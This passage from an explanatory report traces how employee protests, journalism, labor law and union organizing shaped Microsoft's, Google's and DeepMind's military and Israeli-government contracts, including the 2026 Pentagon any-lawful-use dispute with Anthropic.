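But Smith's silence about the protesters proves little, because crediting a sit-in would encourage more of them. Microsoft had named employees' concerns as a reason for the first review, and Smith opened his September message by saying he knew many employees cared about the subject. Pressure from staff probably made it harder for Microsoft to ignore The Guardian's report or let the review drag on. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns against companies' ties to the Israeli military, gave a similar account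 in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. It listed employees among several sources of pressure and said the journalists' revelations had triggered the decision.

Microsoft had other reasons to act. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli business paper Globes that the data sat on European servers and that the company worried about legal and regulatory trouble there. The investigation had also drawn on leaked Microsoft documents. Nobody has said publicly who leaked them, but if employees did, they may have influenced the company more than anyone who signed petitions or marched.

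### What Microsoft kept, and where the data went

Microsoft met a small part of the campaign's demands. It still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, and it still helps protect Israel's networks from attack. In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

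The decision may not have hindered Unit 8200 much. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and it appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August report. If the data did go to Amazon, the protest changed which company stored the calls but did not stop the surveillance. That outcome would be much like Maven's.

Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and promised several reforms (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). It is tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and will review its policies when circumstances change, such as when a war breaks out. Employees can now anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. This gives them a way to object without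 occupying an office, though Microsoft staff decide what happens to each report.

According to Globes, the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers also left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, including whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. Globes also reported that the ministry had already moved much of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google, and wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

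### Why Google and Amazon could not easily do the same

Microsoft said it had a standard commercial relationship with the ministry, which had to follow the same terms of service as any other customer. Those terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Once the company had evidence of a breach, it could switch off particular subscriptions and present this as enforcing a contract that Israel had accepted, without taking a position on the war.

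The no-shutdown clause in the Nimbus contract appears to prevent Google and Amazon from cutting off service. If a discovery like The Guardian's revealed a breach of their terms, they would have to tolerate it or face the contract's penalties. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* described Microsoft as the most vulnerable of the three to protest, because it alone had no special agreement with the Israeli government. Losing the Nimbus tender had left it freer to act.

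The Microsoft case weakens Amazon's defense that it cannot see its customers' workloads. Microsoft's investigators supported parts of the journalists' findings without looking at the ministry's data, relying instead on the company's own business records, such as billing and internal messages. This method left the contents of the files unconfirmed by anyone outside the Israeli military. But Google and Amazon also have business records, and could at least check them.

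The outcome at Microsoft is largely what Pi and colleagues would expect from the factors they identified. Journalists had tied a specific harm to a specific unit, Microsoft had a rule it could enforce, and it could give up one part of the business while keeping the rest. The contract prevents Google and Amazon from enforcing such a rule or giving up only part of the business.

### Do more signatures help?

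If the number of signers decided these disputes, the share of employees who signed should roughly predict the result. The table compares three petitions about military or Israeli government work with one about layoffs. Headcounts come from the companies' financial filings. Google's are for its parent, Alphabet, and the 2026 rows use the count from the end of 2025.

| Petition | Signatures | Employees | Share |
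|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, June 2018 | 4,600 | 89,000 | 5.2% |
| Microsoft, ceasefire petition, 2025 | 1,000 to 1,527 | 228,000 | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Google, letter on military AI, April 2026 | hundreds | 190,000 | about 0.5% at most |
| Google, layoffs, July 2026 | 4,500 | 190,000 | 2.4% |

The Maven letter was signed by by far the highest share of employees and got the clearest result. A petition at Google would need almost 10,000 names to match that share in 2026. But Microsoft's employees got a partial withdrawal with a share below 1%, while Google's April 2026 letter, with a similar share, did not stop the company from working with the Pentagon.

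The shares cannot show that signatures caused any of these outcomes. The petitions asked for different things. Microsoft's was about a ceasefire, which the company could have endorsed without changing a contract, while Google in 2018 only had to let a contract lapse. Signing also takes more nerve after a company has fired protesters, so 1,000 names in 2025 may represent more anger than the same number would have in 2018. People are also more willing to sign when they expect to win, so a petition's good chance of success could be the cause of its many signatures rather than the result. Finally, twenty engineers who run a system the customer depends on could worry managers more than 2,000 people in other departments, and the totals don't distinguish between them.

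Google's employees have not simply stopped signing petitions, since thousands signed the one about layoffs. They may care more about layoffs than about military contracts, or they may think that complaining about layoffs is safer, which it is under the law.

### What US labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees, other than supervisors, who act together for "mutual aid or protection," whether or not they have a union. The Act clearly protects a petition against layoffs, because it concerns the signers' own employment. Protection is much less certain for a petition asking the company to drop a customer.

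In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may also campaign on some matters beyond their own workplace, but that the link to their interests as employees can become too weak for the law to protect them. The earlier *Jefferson Standard* decision (1953) is worse for protesters. The Court let a television station fire technicians for disloyalty because, during a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programs without mentioning the dispute. An engineer who publicly condemns what the company sells, and says nothing about working conditions, is in a similar position. Employees who occupy an office take a further risk, because the Court ruled in 1939 that employers may fire workers who seize their premises.

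Whether the law protects a protest can depend on its subject, as Laurence Berland's case shows. Berland was one of four Google employees fired in November 2019 after protests over the company's work with Customs and Border Protection. He had also organized against Google's decision to hire IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping employers resist unions. Google said he had broken its security rules by looking at colleagues' calendars. In their December 2020 complaint, the labor board's prosecutors alleged that his firing was illegal and treated his opposition to IRI as protected activity. Opposing a consultant hired to keep out unions is plainly about working conditions, even if the employee also objects to a customer.

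The complaint at first left out the other three, including Rebecca Rivers, whose protest focused more narrowly on the border agency. In 2021 the board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, reversed that decision and concluded that they had a case too. The facts had not changed, so the outcome for employees in their position depends partly on who holds that office. The board itself does not appear to have ruled on whether their protest was protected.

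Employees can improve their odds by tying an objection to their own working conditions, for instance by demanding the right to refuse military projects or to know what their code is for. Even a complete legal victory would only get back their jobs and lost pay. The board cannot order a company to cancel a contract. A union would not necessarily change this, because American employers generally do not have to bargain over which customers they serve.

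## How has the campaign affected the debate over AI labs' defense contracts?

No Tech for Apartheid seems to have influenced some of the people in this debate, but there is little sign that it has changed the contracts. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, protested over Project Nimbus in 2024, and anger about Gaza later helped start a union drive there. Google still signed a broad agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Some of the employees who resigned over that agreement were thinking about Nimbus, while others had different reasons.

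### The 2024 letter at DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders said Google had agreed to keep their technology out of military use. On May 16, 2024, a month after the sit-ins at Google's American offices, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organizations. They objected to Google providing AI and cloud services to the Israeli military under Nimbus, among other contracts, and argued that such work broke the company's AI Principles, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

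The letter's timing and subject make it the best evidence that the campaign reached DeepMind. It isn't conclusive, because the signers could have learned about the Nimbus contract from TIME and The Intercept, which were also reporting on it that spring. About 5% of the lab's staff signed, close to the share of Google employees who signed the Maven letter in 2018, but this time Google kept its contracts. Nine months later, Google dropped the list of excluded applications from its AI Principles.

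### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument shifted to the American military. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets a government use an AI system for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused and insisted on keeping its limits against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Anthropic was challenging the label in court. OpenAI made a deal that it said protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract language, according to a Transformer article by Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist. By May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed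 to terms similar to Google's.

Anthropic's case differs from every protest at Google and Microsoft because management set the limits without needing a petition to persuade it, and the company faced the consequences of refusing. The case is therefore poor evidence for the power of employee dissent. It may even have discouraged other companies from listening to their staff, since they could see what the government did to a supplier that refused.

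The any-lawful-use term resembles the Nimbus contract in that the customer's own law sets the main limit and the supplier gives up most of its power to object. The campaigners had complained about such an arrangement for years before the Pentagon asked for one. But this doesn't show that they influenced Anthropic, which had its own reasons for wanting limits.

### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

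On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter opposing a classified deal with the Pentagon. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers wanted Google to "reject any classified workloads," which they called the only way to guarantee that it would not become associated with serious harms.

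The Google signers' demand was broader than Anthropic's, because they wanted Google to stay out of classified work altogether, while Anthropic was willing to do military work with two exceptions. The signers' position makes sense if a company cannot check what happens on a classified network, since it would have to trust the customer to respect any limits. Their demand was also harder for Google to grant, because it would have meant giving up a whole market.

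News of the agreement came the next day. Breese reported that the contract allows any lawful use, including mission planning and weapons targeting. Turner, who was still at DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and had committed to modifying its safety filters for the government. On May 1 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

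Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who later resigned, told Bloomberg that management had responded to staff worries by encouraging employees to trust the company's leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said. If Turner's description of the contract is right, Google can advise the Pentagon or complain to it, but cannot stop a use the government considers lawful.

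### Why people resigned

By August 2026, several employees had said publicly that they resigned over the agreement, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One was René Mayrhofer, a Google director who left in June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from his criticism. Axios counted the employee protests among the pressures on Google, alongside a delayed model and the loss of top researchers to competitors. Those researchers may have left for money or more interesting work, so their departures do not count as protests.

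Liguori has the clearest connection to Nimbus. She has said she knew "nothing" about the contract when she joined DeepMind in May 2023 and learned more about it while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act. She asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels, and has said posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a policy against "aggressive language."

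The Pentagon agreement led her to quit. She stopped working the day after Google announced it, using sick leave and holidays until she formally resigned on October 20. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Her objections had also grown beyond military contracts. She wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil," and she no longer expected the lab's technology to do more good than harm.

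Liguori saw the Israeli and American contracts as a single problem. "If we accepted this modus operandi," she told Breese, "we were basically legitimizing what has been tested in Gaza to become the standard." Her argument is the one No Tech for Apartheid makes about Nimbus, applied to a new customer. But she may have reached it on her own or through the news, and in her published account she does not credit the campaign with changing her mind.

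Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in the same month. His quoted reasons were about who would oversee military and classified uses of AI, and about oversight of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), neither of which depends on an opinion about Israel.

Turner took up the issue for different reasons. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he wrote that his efforts began after Department of Homeland Security agents killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's supply chain. He turned to military AI when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and he worried that Google would give in to similar threats. His summary of his reasons does not mention Nimbus.

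Turner drafted a 25-page proposal to let Google take the contract with limits. It included contract language and oversight mechanisms, and he says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not cave, nobody evaluated the proposal, and Google then quietly signed. Turner also says that Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, maintained that the company's AI principles "haven't changed." That statement is defensible if Hassabis meant the commitments Google kept, such as weighing benefits against risks, but Google had removed its list of excluded applications over a year earlier.

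Some senior people at Google took a public position, including Jeff Dean, one of its most prominent AI scientists, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. For Turner, at least, Anthropic's refusal seems to have been a more immediate influence than the campaign against Nimbus.

### The union drive

The union drive is the most organized dissent at DeepMind so far. In May 2026 its London employees asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would mean that Google accepts, voluntarily or under a legal order, that the unions bargain for a group of its workers. The CWU said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted an independent ethics body and a "right of moral refusal," which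 would let employees turn down certain projects.

The organizers give more than one reason for the union drive. Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces it to Google's decision in 2025 to abandon its commitments on weapons and surveillance. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that much of the impetus came from concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One member told her they had joined because AI helps authoritarian governments in general, among which the member included the current American one. Gaza was clearly an important reason for the drive, but the organizers have also recruited people who care more about other issues, which is sensible if they want to win a vote.

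The CWU reported that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize." Both statements can be true, because the CWU had polled its own members and nobody had yet balloted the whole staff. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind's employees as a group want.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily on May 19 but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognize a union.

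To apply, a union must show that at least 10% of the workers it wants to represent are already members, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In May, the CWU and Fortune put the size of that group at about 1,000 or slightly more, but Steinhorn put it at 1,200 on December 1. At the higher figure, the unions would need at least 120 members.

The rest of the process became easier for unions on April 6, 2026. They no longer have to show in advance that most of the workers are likely to support them, and they can win a ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, at least 40% of all the workers also had to vote in favor, or 480 out of 1,200. The organizers hope more than half the office will vote. If 600 people do, 301 votes would now be enough.

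Steinhorn wrote that the employees would vote "soon" but gave no date. The committee does not appear to have published an order for a ballot, so the vote is not yet certain.

### What could the union bargain over?

Even a clear win would not give the union a legal right to negotiate over work for the Pentagon or Israel. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, Google argues that workers may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

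Google is mostly right about what the law can force it to do. Recognition ordered by the committee covers "pay, hours and holidays," according to the official *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*. But the law lets the two sides discuss other matters too. In *Method Agreed*, a decision in an unrelated case, the committee wrote that bargaining also covers "any other matters agreed by the parties." So Google could agree to negotiate a right of refusal, but the union would have to give it a reason to.

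A strike is the obvious way for employees to put pressure on AI companies. Liguori told Steinhorn that these companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, though she added that nobody was close to striking. The employees also believe they are hard to replace, and said DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years. They have an interest in sounding strong before a ballot, but Google has lost researchers to competitors, which gives their claim some support.

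British law would make a strike against a particular customer risky. It protects strikes over disputes that are mainly about employment, such as pay or the duties of a job. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking the BBC's broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest against apartheid, ruling that this was not an employment dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the staff might have had a case if they had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords warned in 1982 that unions could not turn any dispute into an employment dispute this way. Still, the law is probably more likely to protect a demand for the right to refuse certain work than a demand that Google drop the Pentagon.

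The right of refusal is hard to apply to general-purpose models, however. An engineer on Project Maven could have refused to work on drone footage, but many DeepMind researchers work on Gemini, which Google sells to all kinds of customers. Someone who improves its reasoning for students may also be improving it for military planners. Liguori worked on saving electricity and still felt complicit. A right to refuse particular projects would not have solved her problem, which may be why the organizers are also asking for an ethics body.

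### The non-disparagement clause

DeepMind's employees have won one concession since Liguori resigned, over a non-disparagement clause in their contracts that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Liguori made the agreement public and spoke to reporters anyway. She said she had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different." After some research, she concluded that no other leading AI lab had such a restrictive clause.

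In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) draws on a Washington Post report of November 3 to describe an internal discussion about the clause. Dozens of employees joined, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. It was unclear whether Google would sue, or whether a court would side with it. One employee said the clause worked even if it was unenforceable, because "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

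That week, a Google executive told the UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized it after leaving. By December 1, Google was also looking to amend the existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. Until it does, former employees are relying on the executive's assurance, which does not cover current employees.

Liguori probably deserves much of the credit, since Google retreated about two weeks after her resignation and within days of the Post's report. No Tech for Apartheid can also plausibly claim some indirect credit, because she first became an activist over Nimbus. But Google conceded little, much as it did when it ended forced arbitration after the 2018 walkout. The main benefit is that future dissenters can explain in public why they left.

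### Should employees have a veto?

Executives who defend military work usually argue that a democracy needs it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country is going to be in trouble." Satya Nadella, defending the HoloLens contract, argued that elected governments, rather than a company's staff, should decide what the armed forces may use. Some 600 unelected signers are about 0.3% of the people who work for Google's parent company.

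Pichai has made a different argument, about what a workplace is for. Two days after the 2024 sit-ins, plainly in response to the campaign, he wrote to employees that Google "is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics." If employees could veto customers, he would also have to decide which employees to listen to, since some support Israel or want to work for the Pentagon.

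The dissenters reply that "lawful" is too weak a limit. A government interprets its own law, often in secret, and few laws were written with AI targeting or AI surveillance in mind. Turner responds to the argument about competition with China by saying that Google can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from President Trump. The appeal to elections is also less persuasive to workers in London than to those in Seattle. Liguori, an Italian living in Britain, and many of her colleagues cannot vote in the United States or Israel, though both governments may use their work.

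The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "veto" can mean several kinds of power. A right of refusal would let individuals avoid work they find immoral while leaving Google free to assign it to someone else. Turner's proposal would have let Google keep the Pentagon as a customer on certain conditions. Neither would give a minority of employees control over the company. The objection about unelected engineers applies much better to the demand that Google end all military use by Israel and the United States. The union's organizers have not said how they would settle the matter if most of their colleagues disagreed with that demand.
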